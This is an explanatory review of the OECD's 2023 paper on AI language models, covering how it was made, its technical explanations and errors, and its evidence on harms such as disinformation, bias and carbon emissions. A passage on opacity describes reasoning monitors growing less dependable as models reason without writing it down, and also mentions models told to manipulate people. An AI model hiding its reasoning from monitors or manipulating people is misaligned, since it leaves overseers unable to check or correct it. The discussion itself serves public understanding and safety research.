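# The OECD's 2023 paper on AI language models and their governance

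## What is the OECD's 2023 paper, and how was it made?

The OECD's *AI language models* (2023), subtitled *Technological, socio-economic and policy considerations*, is a 53-page paper on the kind of artificial intelligence behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, published it as No. 352 of its Digital Economy Papers on 13 April 2023, four and a half months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The OECD's staff wrote it for government officials. They explain how language models work, survey national programmes, and discuss risks, economic effects and policy options.

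### An adviser with few binding powers

The OECD dates from 1961 and had 38 member countries when the paper came out. Its Council, on which all the members sit, can adopt Decisions, which the OECD describes as binding on every member that did not abstain. The Council can also adopt Recommendations, which have no legal force and carry only "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them". The organisation's main text on AI, the OECD AI Principles, is a Recommendation. The 2023 paper has less authority than a Recommendation. It is a piece of analysis and commits no government to anything, so statements such as "Policy makers must encourage all actors" are advice.

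The OECD's permanent staff, the secretariat, prepared the paper in consultation with delegates to the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO). The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), now the Digital Policy Committee, then approved it for release. CDEP brings together delegates from the member governments, and it created AIGO in 2022 as its work on AI grew. The paper therefore has more standing than the OECD blog article that presented it the same week, *As language models and generative AI take the world by storm* (the launch post from here on), which carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' own.

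### The basic terms

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that analyses or produces human language. It includes machine translation, speech recognition and chatbots. Most of these tools are built around a language model. The 2023 paper describes language models vaguely, as "models designed to represent the language domain", while the launch post defines them more plainly as "statistical predictors of the next word".

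Given the words "The minister opened the", a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, a high one to "meeting" and a very low one to "giraffe". The program picks a likely candidate, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A few hundred repetitions produce a letter or a summary. The probabilities come from training, in which the model processes large amounts of text and a procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions.

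A large language model (LLM) is a language model with billions of parameters, trained on very large amounts of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has more than 170 billion parameters. There is no firm minimum size, and the 2023 paper's table of "smaller" language models includes models with up to 11 billion parameters.

### The ten OECD AI Principles

The paper takes its structure from two older OECD schemes. The more important one is the AI Principles, which the Council adopted on 22 May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The 36 member countries at the time signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the OECD's announcement (2019). An expert group of more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society had done the preparatory work in four meetings.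 A month after the adoption, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

The Council has since revised the text, but the 2023 paper follows the version of 2019. Its first five principles concern AI systems and apply to everyone who builds, deploys or operates them:

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment.
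- 1.2, human-centred values and fairness. Those responsible for AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, equality and labour rights, and should build in safeguards that leave room for human judgement.
- 1.3, transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Those it affects should be able to understand the result, and to challenge it if it harms them.
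- 1.4, robustness, security and safety. Systems should function properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions, without "unreasonable safety risk". In 2019 this principle also covered the tracing of data and decisions, and risk management.
- 1.5, accountability. Organisations and individuals should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other four principles, each according to its role.

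The other five are recommendations to governments:

- 2.1, investing in research and development. Governments should fund AI research for the long term and encourage private investment.
- 2.2, fostering a digital ecosystem. Developers need data, computing power and ways to share knowledge, and governments should help to provide them.
- 2.3, an enabling policy environment. Rules should let trustworthy AI move from research into use, with room for experiments along the way.
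- 2.4, human capacity and labour transitions. Governments should equip people with skills and support workers whose jobs change or disappear.
- 2.5, international co-operation. Countries should work together on standards and share what they know.

The ten principles date from 2019 and were not written with essay-writing chatbots in mind, so the 2023 paper had to fit a new subject under them. Where it puts some topics is hard to guess from the principles' names. Disinformation comes under 1.2, which covers human-centred values. The cost of training a model comes under 1.1, next to its carbon emissions. Whether language models should send emails or make purchases on their own, probably the most far-sighted question in the paper, comes at the end of 1.5. Copyright appears in the executive summary but has no heading under any principle.

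### The five headings of the Classification Framework

The second scheme is a checklist of 37 criteria, grouped under five headings, for describing an AI system. The OECD (2022) published it in February 2022 as the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. One of its worked examples is a credit-scoring system, which a bank uses to decide on loans.

| Heading | What it covers | Answers for the credit-scoring system |
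|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Users, people affected, their ability to opt out, effects on rights and well-being | A bank employee uses it; consumers cannot opt out; it may affect equality and property rights |
| Economic Context | Sector, business function, importance for essential services, scale | Finance; in broad use; a failure would affect essential services |
| Data & Input | Where the data come from, who owns them, whether they identify people | Personal data under the person's name, partly from the applicant and partly from payment records |
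| AI Model | Type of model, how its makers built it, who owns it | A proprietary mix of human-written rules and statistics |
| Task & Output | What the system does and how independently it acts | Forecasting, with low autonomy |

The framework suits a case like this one because the system does one job in one setting. The OECD tested the framework in June 2021 with an online survey that asked the public to classify several systems. The survey received more than 850 responses, of which 151 were complete. Respondents agreed most on specific systems and least on general ones such as voice assistants, and they did better with the social and economic criteria than with the technical ones. The OECD concluded that the framework works best for specific applications.

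A general-purpose language model is nearly the opposite of a specific application, since anyone in any sector may use it. The 2023 paper concedes that the framework "is primarily designed to classify applied AI systems", but uses it anyway, with GPT-3 as the test case. Karine Perset, who led the drafting of the framework, wrote the paper's analysis with Luis Aranda, who had also worked on the framework.

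### Who wrote it, and whom they asked

Andras Hlacs, Sharon Ho and Laura Galindo did the research, the interviews and the first drafting. The 2023 paper has no methods section, so its acknowledgements are the only account of how they worked.

They interviewed 21 people. Seven worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets and had led development of the open language model BLOOM. Four came from the European Language Grid, an online catalogue of European language technology. Three came from Google's subsidiary DeepMind and one from Meta. The rest included a representative of a European standards committee, an employee of the speech-recognition company Nuance and an academic from Florida.

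Another list names 15 people who contributed in writing. Ten worked for governments or public authorities in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Korea, Latvia, Mexico, Norway, Spain and the United States. The best known of the others is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The paper cites that textbook in its box on human-level AI. AIGO's delegates and the national contacts for the OECD's database of AI policies also supplied material.

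This is a sensible way to find out what specialists were worried about at the time and which programmes governments wanted to report. It cannot establish how often a given harm occurs or whether any of the programmes worked. The paper relies on the studies it cites for such claims, so each claim is only as reliable as the study behind it. The paper has little original data beyond a couple of charts, one of which counts the datasets on Hugging Face by language. Readers also cannot trace what came from the interviews, because the text attributes no statement to an interview and the questions are unpublished.

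Eleven of the 21 interviewees worked at DeepMind, Hugging Face or Meta, all of which appear in the paper's box of notable LLM developers. One Hugging Face employee, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, is on both lists. Another interviewee, Laura Weidinger of DeepMind, was the lead author of a 2021 catalogue of the harms language models can do. The paper reprints its six categories, so it would be too simple to infer that the companies got a friendly write-up. Any influence is more likely to show in the choice of examples. The paper presents BLOOM as an example of good practice under several principles, and part of its description of BLOOM is Hugging Face's own statement.

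OpenAI is missing from both lists, although its models are the most prominent in the paper. The paper's information about ChatGPT's behaviour and GPT-4's reliability comes largely from company announcements, which it attributes with "according to OpenAI" or a similar phrase.

### A text that changed after its approval

The dates do not line up as neatly as the foreword suggests.

| Date | Event |
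|---|---|
| 2022 | Year in the paper's document number, DSTI/CDEP/AIGO(2022)1 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 10 March 2023 | CDEP approves the paper by written procedure, without a meeting |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date of the open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models |
| 5 April 2023 | Latest date on which the drafters consulted a web page they cite |
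| 13 April 2023 | Publication |
| 23 May 2023 | Date on the copy in the OECD's committee archive |

The committee approved the paper on 10 March, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4, so somebody must have added the sentences about the model's test results later. The additions include a mention of GPT-4 in the executive summary and, in the section on regulation, a mention of the pause letter, which Russell signed and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised. The archive copy is from late May, so some changes could in principle have been made after publication, but the launch post already contains the GPT-4 passage almost word for word. The foreword gives only the one approval date, so it is unclear whether delegates saw the additions.

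The project probably began before ChatGPT as a survey of language technology, and the drafters updated it when the subject suddenly became famous. The OECD gives no start date for the work and no dates for the interviews, so this is an inference from several details. OECD document numbers seem to record when a file was opened, since the Classification Framework has a number from 2020 but CDEP approved it only in January 2022. The first chapter is about translation services, speech recognition and collections of text in national languages, and its sources are mostly from 2020 to 2022. The choice of interviewees fits a study of language technology better than one of chatbots. A sentence on Korea says the government "was planned to release" more data in 2022, which looks like a statement about future plans that an editor only partly changed to the past tense.

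If that is right, the older parts of the paper drew on months of research and consultation, but the passages on GPT-4 and the pause letter drew on a few weeks' worth at most. These newer passages were the ones that caught readers' attention in April 2023.

### What is in it

The paper has executive summaries in English and French, followed by three chapters. Chapter 1 is the survey of national programmes, with entries for 25 countries, 17 of them OECD members. There is no entry for the United States, where OpenAI, Google and Meta are based. Chapter 2 explains language models using the five headings of the Classification Framework, and includes boxes on notable LLMs and on artificial general intelligence, the idea of a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Chapter 3, the longest, goes through the ten AI Principles in order, setting out the risks and policy considerations under each.

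Annex A is a one-page summary of four theories of how children learn language, from B. F. Skinner's view that they imitate their parents to Jerome Bruner's emphasis on interaction with caregivers. The chapters barely use it. Annex B applies the Classification Framework to GPT-3, in a table taken from the framework's 2022 report.

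## How does the paper explain language models, and was it right?

The technical part of the 2023 paper depends on one paragraph about the Transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3, ChatGPT and most of their rivals. The drafters call the design "the critical conceptual breakthrough" and list its components as positional encodings, attention and self-attention. They attribute its success only to its ability to process text in parallel, whereas older networks processed it in sequence. This is roughly right, but the paragraph leaves out what the network computes and does not mention next-word prediction.

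### How a Transformer predicts a word

A Transformer works on numbers, so the program first splits the text into tokens (words or word fragments) and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. Older designs, called recurrent neural networks, took in tokens one after another, which preserved their order. A Transformer takes them all in at once, so without further information "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give it the same three vectors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, added to each vector a second one, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's position. They built it from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, and encodings that the network learned worked about equally well.

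Attention then mixes information between tokens. From each token's vector the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, its own included, and uses the results as weights for adding up the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with one token per row, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

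In the example "Ministers often disagree", each word has an invented key of two numbers, so d = 2. The query for the last word, "disagree", is (1, 0).

| Word | Key | Query times key | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |
| often | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| disagree | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |

The new vector for "disagree" is the sum of 40% of the value of "Ministers", 20% of the value of "often" and 40% of its own value. If the values were the single numbers 10, 0 and 5, the result would be 6. The products are divided by √d because long vectors tend to give large ones. Without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this hampers training.

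The largest version of GPT-3 has 96 layers, according to OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each layer runs 96 of these calculations side by side, with keys of 128 numbers. After each attention step, a small network processes every token's vector separately. After the last layer, the program turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable.

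### What the explanation gets wrong

*AI Language Models* says that self-attention allows "later parts of the input sequence to interact" with earlier ones. This is true of models such as Google's BERT, which use the words on both sides of a gap, but wrong for the models that made the subject famous. GPT-3 is a Transformer decoder, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, and a decoder hides later words. In the example, when the network computes the new vector for "often", the program replaces the score for "disagree" with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Training needs this mask because the network predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy the answer from the following position.

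The paper also misstates the difference between attention and self-attention. They differ in where the keys and values come from. The 2017 Transformer, a translation system, used attention to connect each word of the German output with the words of the English input. Self-attention connects the words of a single text with one another, and it is the only kind that GPT-type models need.

The claim about parallel processing is sound for training. Vaswani and colleagues trained their best English-German system in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and it beat all earlier systems by more than two points on BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations. Parallel processing also speeds up the reading of a long prompt. It does much less to speed up writing a long answer, because the model produces one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it.

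The 2023 paper makes a more consequential mistake when it twice explains "hallucinations" as "making up facts if a right answer is not found in the training data". This suggests that a language model searches its training data for answers, but GPT-3 has no copy of that data to search. It computes a likely continuation from its parameters, and the result can be false even when the training text contained the right answer many times. An official who took the OECD's definition literally might conclude that more data would solve the problem.

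The description of training on human feedback is better. A pure next-word predictor may respond to a question with five more questions, because exam papers look like that. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn such a model into ChatGPT. People compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. The paper says the method is used to "directly optimise" the language model with human feedback, which leaves out the second model. The omission matters a little, because the language model learns to produce what raters are likely to approve of, and a confident mistake can score well.

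### Size, data and compute

In early 2023 people usually compared language models by their number of parameters. The OECD paper's chart of the field does the same, using an outside estimate for GPT-4 because OpenAI had not disclosed the figure. But the paper also says that developers were starting to abandon the belief that more parameters automatically mean better performance, and that the amounts of training data and compute (the number of calculations in training) matter too.

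This was correct, and the best evidence for it was in a study that the drafters cite but do not describe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between a bigger model and more text. The budget is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model therefore means halving the text. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

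$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that no model can remove, because language is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. A huge model trained on little text has a tiny second term but a large third one, which means the developer has used the computing budget badly. DeepMind's researchers concluded that model and text should grow in equal proportion. By that rule, their model Gopher was about four times too big, so they trained a smaller one, Chinchilla, to check.

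| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, by the rough formula | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The two budgets were the same by the team's more exact count. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also needs less computing power to run because it is a quarter of the size. The comparison is limited because these were the only two comparable runs at that scale, and the team had changed a few training details between them. The team also warned that Chinchilla, with four times as much training text, was more likely to have been trained on some of the test passages, so they put less weight on the pure text-prediction tests. Still, a gain of seven to eleven points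 for a much smaller model is hard to explain if the number of parameters is what matters.

The OECD lists Gopher and Chinchilla in its box of notable LLMs. It gives their parameter counts and says that Chinchilla reportedly outperformed Gopher, but omits the token counts that would explain why. It also cites Hoffmann and colleagues right after a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, as if the two agreed. Both studies found that model size, data and compute matter, but they disagree about how to divide a compute budget between size and data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times as big and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing each about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the difference to the earlier study's training settings, which had made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

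Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers now train some small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, which wastes some compute in training but saves much more when millions of people use the model. This is why the OECD's remark that efficiently trained small models hold "significant promise" has held up.

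### Did a small model match GPT-3?

The OECD's evidence for small models is weaker than it looks. Its 2023 paper claims that, with better training methods, small models such as ALBERT can perform about as well as GPT-3. The claim relies on *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), which compared the models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and working out which noun a pronoun refers to.

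Their method turns each task into a gap to fill. To classify a restaurant review, the program adds "It was ___" to the end and checks whether the model gives "great" or "terrible" the higher probability. They fine-tuned ALBERT (adjusted its parameters) separately for each task, using 32 labelled examples and, for most tasks, thousands of unlabelled ones. GPT-3 received its 32 examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. ALBERT, the smaller model, averaged 74.0 points with the basic method and 75.4 with a refined one, against 71.8 for GPT-3.

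So the claim is true of SuperGLUE, and the result is impressive for a model with 223 million parameters (the OECD's table lists a version with 31 million). But ALBERT cannot do everything GPT-3 does, because the method produces a set of specialised classifiers, none of which can draft a letter. On one of the eight tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, both models scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. A model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the full training sets, averaged 89.3. The lesson for governments is narrower than the OECD's sentence. An office that has some examples and needs to sort incoming mail into ten categories probably does not need a giant model.

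### GPT-3 on a form

Several of Annex B's answers about GPT-3 are wrong or out of date, and the oddest is "Deterministic". In a draft of the framework, the OECD (2021) explained the word as "one outcome", as opposed to a probabilistic model "of distribution of outcomes". GPT-3 computes a distribution of outcomes at every step. The program then usually picks a token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. A user can also set the program to take the most probable token every time. Since the form is about how people use the model, "Deterministic" could charitably be read as describing that setting, but then the right answer would be that it depends on the setting. The OECD's final framework links this question to testing, because the outputs of a probabilistic model may be hard to reproduce, and anyone who trusted the annex might think it enough to test a prompt once.

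Another answer says that GPT-3 evolves "during operation through passive interaction". The framework's example is a model that has to adapt to a continuous stream of stock prices. GPT-3's parameters, however, stay fixed after training, whatever its users type. The drafters may have been thinking of GPT-3's best-known ability, picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. That is learning only in a loose sense. It happens "without gradient steps", as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts it, meaning that no parameter changes, and the effect is gone in the next conversation unless the user supplies the examples again. OpenAI did release new versions, but they came from the developer's decisions and not from the model's use. The difference matters for regulators because somebody has to keep re-examining a model that changes in use, while a fixed model needs a new examination when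 the developer replaces it.

In the framework, "narrow deployment" means use at the level of one company or one small region. That rating may have been defensible while OpenAI still kept a waiting list for GPT-3, but not by April 2023, at least for the technology as a whole. The 2023 paper itself refers to the "widespread adoption" of ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on an improved version of GPT-3. Annex B's answer to the question about business functions is "Any". The annex also rates GPT-3 as a prototype, two levels below a finished product in normal use.

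"Low autonomy" is the most defensible of the four. The OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), a set of slides for the framework's launch, gives the reason: a human has to act before the generated text has any effect. This was a fair description of a person typing into a text box, but it depends on how the model is used. If a programmer connects the same GPT-3 to a mail server, with no person in between, autonomy is high even though the model hasn't changed. Autonomy is hard to rate even for a simple system. The credit-scoring example is "medium" in the slides but "low" in the framework, which was published the same month.

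The slides also include a warning that "nearly all responses depend on the specific application context", with medical advice, content filtering and creative writing as examples. Annex B omits the warning and gives "Context-dependent" as an answer only twice. A form for finished applications has one line for each question, so whoever fills it in must choose one use and ignore the others. It covers what a system does but has no line for what a model could do if asked, which is the more important question about a general-purpose model. The closest line is the one on evaluation methods, where the annex has "TBD".

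One line does suit GPT-3, the one on whether the developer offers a single model to everyone, lets customers adapt it, or builds it for one client. According to the framework, the developer is usually best placed to manage the risks of a shared model, but much of the responsibility moves to the customer who retrains one. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a shared model and also let customers fine-tune it. The entry in Annex B is only "Context-dependent". Two forms would have worked better, one for the model, which its developer fills in once, and a shorter one for each application.

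### Two expectations about progress

In the 2023 paper, the OECD makes few predictions, but it expects language models to use "greater and greater amounts of input data, parameters and compute". This wrongly implies that the three must grow together. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more text. Developers who train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter are also choosing more text over a bigger model. The OECD also leaves out of its forecast better methods that let developers get more from each unit of compute, even though the paper's box on efficient training describes a project that sped up training as much as sevenfold.

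The other expectation is in the box on artificial general intelligence (AGI), where the OECD writes that "narrow AI largely remains the current state-of-the-art" and that AGI might arrive "perhaps sometime during the 21st century". The OECD quotes Microsoft researchers who saw GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI, but the box's other sources are a 2016 textbook and a 2019 OECD report. The word "narrow" was already a poor fit for a model whose business function was given as "Any".

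Progress had been faster than forecast even before the OECD wrote this. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score any model would reach by June 2023, and their average answer was 63.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a score of 67.6% for Chinchilla in March 2022, more than a year before that date. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and human experts average 89.8%. Such results were a reason to take short timetables seriously, though high exam marks do not prove general intelligence.

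The box defines AGI as a list of abilities but sets no threshold for any of them, so the definition cannot be used to tell when a system stops being narrow. The date given for AGI, "sometime during the 21st century", is so broad that nothing before 2101 could prove it wrong, and it gave governments no reason to prepare for an early arrival.

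## What harms and economic effects does it identify, and on what evidence?

The 2023 paper begins its chapter on risks with a box listing six areas of harm from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 paper divides these areas into 21 risks and marks each as "observed" or "anticipated". The OECD reprints the six headings with a one-line definition of each but leaves out the marks, so its readers cannot tell documented harms from forecasts.

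| Area | Risks in the catalogue | Example | Where the OECD discusses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | A model works worse for some social groups | 1.1 and 1.2 |
| Information hazards | 3 | A model reveals private data | 1.2 and 1.4 |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | A user follows bad medical advice | 1.2 |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Fraudsters write personalised scams | 1.2 and 1.4 |
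| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | Users overestimate a system that seems human | 1.5 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Jobs get worse, or computing uses a lot of energy | 1.1, 2.2 and 2.4 |

Weidinger and colleagues finished their work in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They left out most harms from training models, as well as any risk that depends on abilities they expected to be several years away. The OECD paper covers some of the training harms, with passages on emissions and on the people who label data. It also adds opacity, market concentration and the quality of online text. It doesn't mention that Weidinger and colleagues left out risks from those later abilities.

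### Disinformation

The OECD stresses disinformation more than any other harm. It warns of "deception at a wide scale" that fact-checking, media literacy and detection tools would struggle to counter. The paper argues that false text is now easy to produce, that readers may be unable to recognise it, and that democracy will suffer as public trust declines. The only source it gives for this warning is a 2022 OECD note about online untruths in general. The paper also cites a February 2023 New York Times article on disinformation researchers' alarm about chatbots, but only for how OpenAI monitors ChatGPT's content.

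The claim about the cost of influence operations has held up best. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how far 17 models will assist with such operations, they used to need large budgets and staffs, and current models can write persuasive posts in dozens of languages for almost nothing. Evidence from a real campaign comes from *Generative propaganda*, in which Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the output of a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them about as persuasive as the older ones. The study covers only that one site.

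*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), a source for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had people chat by text with a human and a machine at once for five minutes. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. This supports the OECD's point about readers, although a chat is different from a news article.

The evidence on democracy is much thinner. *InfoOps Bench* cites experiments in which AI-written text shifted people's attitudes, and others in which models told to manipulate people changed those people's beliefs and behaviour on policy, finance and health. The safety report also cites *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, whose finding is its title. In all these experiments, the people shown the text had agreed to take part. A real campaign has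 to find its audience first, and producing articles cheaply does little to help with that. The OECD was right about the supply of such text, but nobody has shown as large an effect on democracy as it feared.

The OECD also describes two EU-funded detection projects, relying on the European Commission's project pages and giving no results. Fandango looks for features of meaning that are typical of fake news. GoodNews looks at how a story spreads, for example whether it has far more shares than likes on Facebook. This difference matters more than the OECD suggests, because a language model can rewrite a false story in the style of a news agency, making Fandango's approach less reliable without affecting GoodNews, which ignores the writing. To fool GoodNews, a campaign would need many fake accounts that imitate ordinary sharing. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper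 on the risks for Africa, raises roughly this concern about "swarms" of AI-run accounts.

### Two meanings of "bias"

The OECD's main claim about bias is that models reproduce the stereotypes in their training text, but the paper gives no measurements of this. Its list of types of bias comes from an earlier OECD report, and its account of auditing methods comes from the blog of the company Holistic AI. The one experiment it cites is a DeepMind study in which one language model writes test questions for another. This method finds biases but does not remove them, although the OECD describes it as "resolving biases".

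Later research supports the main claim with an example the OECD did not consider. In a 2026 *Nature* study summarised in *InfoOps Bench*, Waight and colleagues found that models rate governments more favourably when asked in the language of a country with tight media control. State media have shaped the text from which the models learned that language.

The paper then makes a plain mistake. It says that the more parameters there are, "the less the model is exposed to certain types of bias". The source is a 2020 blog post by M. Goel, *The Bias-Variance Trade-Off*, which is about statistics. There, the word has nothing to do with prejudice:

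$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

When you train the same kind of model many times, each on a different sample of data, bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions differ from one another, and noise is the randomness that no model can predict. A straight line fitted to a curve misses in the same places every time, so its bias is high. Extra parameters let the line bend, which lowers the bias but often raises the variance.

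If 90% of the training sentences about nurses use "she", a model that gives "she" a probability of 90% matches the text exactly and has no statistical bias, but it has also fully learned the stereotype. More parameters can therefore make a model reproduce prejudice more faithfully. The OECD adds "omitted-variable bias" in brackets, but this is a third kind of bias, an error in estimating the effect of one factor, such as education on wages, because the analysis leaves out a related one, such as age. An official who trusted this passage might buy a bigger model to make a service fairer, but the blog post gives no evidence that this would work.

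### Privacy and security

For privacy, the OECD relies on Weidinger and colleagues, who distinguish leaks from inferences. A model leaks when it repeats private information from its training text, such as a phone number, and infers when it works out something private, such as a person's religion, from other details. The OECD mentions both, but its practical advice is mainly to choose datasets carefully and help developers follow privacy law. This works better against leaks, because deleting a phone number from the training text stops the model from repeating it, while deleting such details doesn't remove the general knowledge that makes inference possible.

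The OECD takes its list of security misuses, which includes malware and personalised fraud, from the same catalogue and gives no actual case. It backs its warning about open-source models with a 2021 trade article on open-source software. Companies have since published cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, describes accounts the company banned for developing malware, running job scams and spreading covert propaganda. The OECD was right about the kinds of misuse, but these reports cannot show how common they are, because a company sees only what happens on its own service and chooses what to publish.

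### Opacity and over-reliance

According to the OECD, even the developers of language models "often do not understand how variables are combined to make predictions". It cites its own 2022 report on the environmental footprint of AI for the description of neural networks as "black boxes", an unusual source for that claim. The claim is still correct. A developer can read every parameter of a model, but the parameters have no labels, and a single answer may depend on billions of them.

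The difficulty of explaining a model's answers is a different problem from a company keeping its model secret, but the OECD treats the two together. It praises BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B because their makers published so much about them. Publication lets outsiders run and test a model, but it doesn't explain why the model produced a particular answer. The OECD wants people to have that explanation so that they can challenge the answer.

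Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside these networks. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network, by breaking it down into components and describing how they interact. This proved difficult, and by December 2026 the team had turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. These two leading teams' lowered ambitions are strong evidence for the OECD's claim, because companies would much rather announce that they understand their products.

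An easier way to monitor a model is to read what it writes. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of trouble. Lindsey warns that this method is becoming less dependable because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The alternative is to inspect activations, the numbers a network computes while it works. Anthropic already runs monitors that do this, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The OECD's warning that poor understanding leads to "inability to constrain behaviour" still holds.

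The OECD calls over-reliance a "well-known risk" but cites no source for it. It argues that people trust models more as the models improve. Users soon learn to check a model that gets one answer in five wrong, but if it gets only one in 200 wrong, most will probably stop checking and miss the error. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), also among the safety report's sources, offers some indirect support. In its experiment, a model steered quiz-takers towards wrong answers more successfully than humans who were paid to do so. The experiment measured persuasion, though, not how much people trust a machine because it is a machine.

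### The carbon figures

The OECD's best-known number on the environment is wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. It says that training a large Transformer produces 284,000 kg of CO2, as much as five cars over their lifetimes, and attributes this to Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Their figure for one training run of the large Transformer is 192 pounds, or about 87 kg. They worked it out from the power of the equipment (1,515 watts), the training time (84 hours) and a factor of 1.58 for cooling and other overheads:

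$$\frac{1.58\times 84\times 1515}{1000}\approx 201\ \text{kWh},\qquad 201\times 0.954\approx 192\ \text{lb}$$

The 0.954 is the average number of pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of American electricity.

The estimate of 284,000 kg (626,155 pounds) is for a neural architecture search, in which a program tried thousands of model designs to find a better one. A developer does this once for a whole class of problems and can reuse the result. Google had run the search on about 15,000 candidate models. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated its emissions as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate. Strubell's team had assumed a larger model and larger batches of data than Google used, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average data centre. Google's faster chips and more efficient data centre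 accounted for the rest of the difference.

| What the figure covers | CO2 (kg) |
|---|---|
| One training run of the large Transformer, Strubell and colleagues | 87 |
| The same run with the higher power use that Patterson and colleagues measured | 136 |
| Architecture search, Strubell and colleagues | 284,000 |
| The same search with the smaller model, average data centre | 15,200 |
| The same search on Google's equipment | 3,200 |
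| One training run of GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues | 552,000 |

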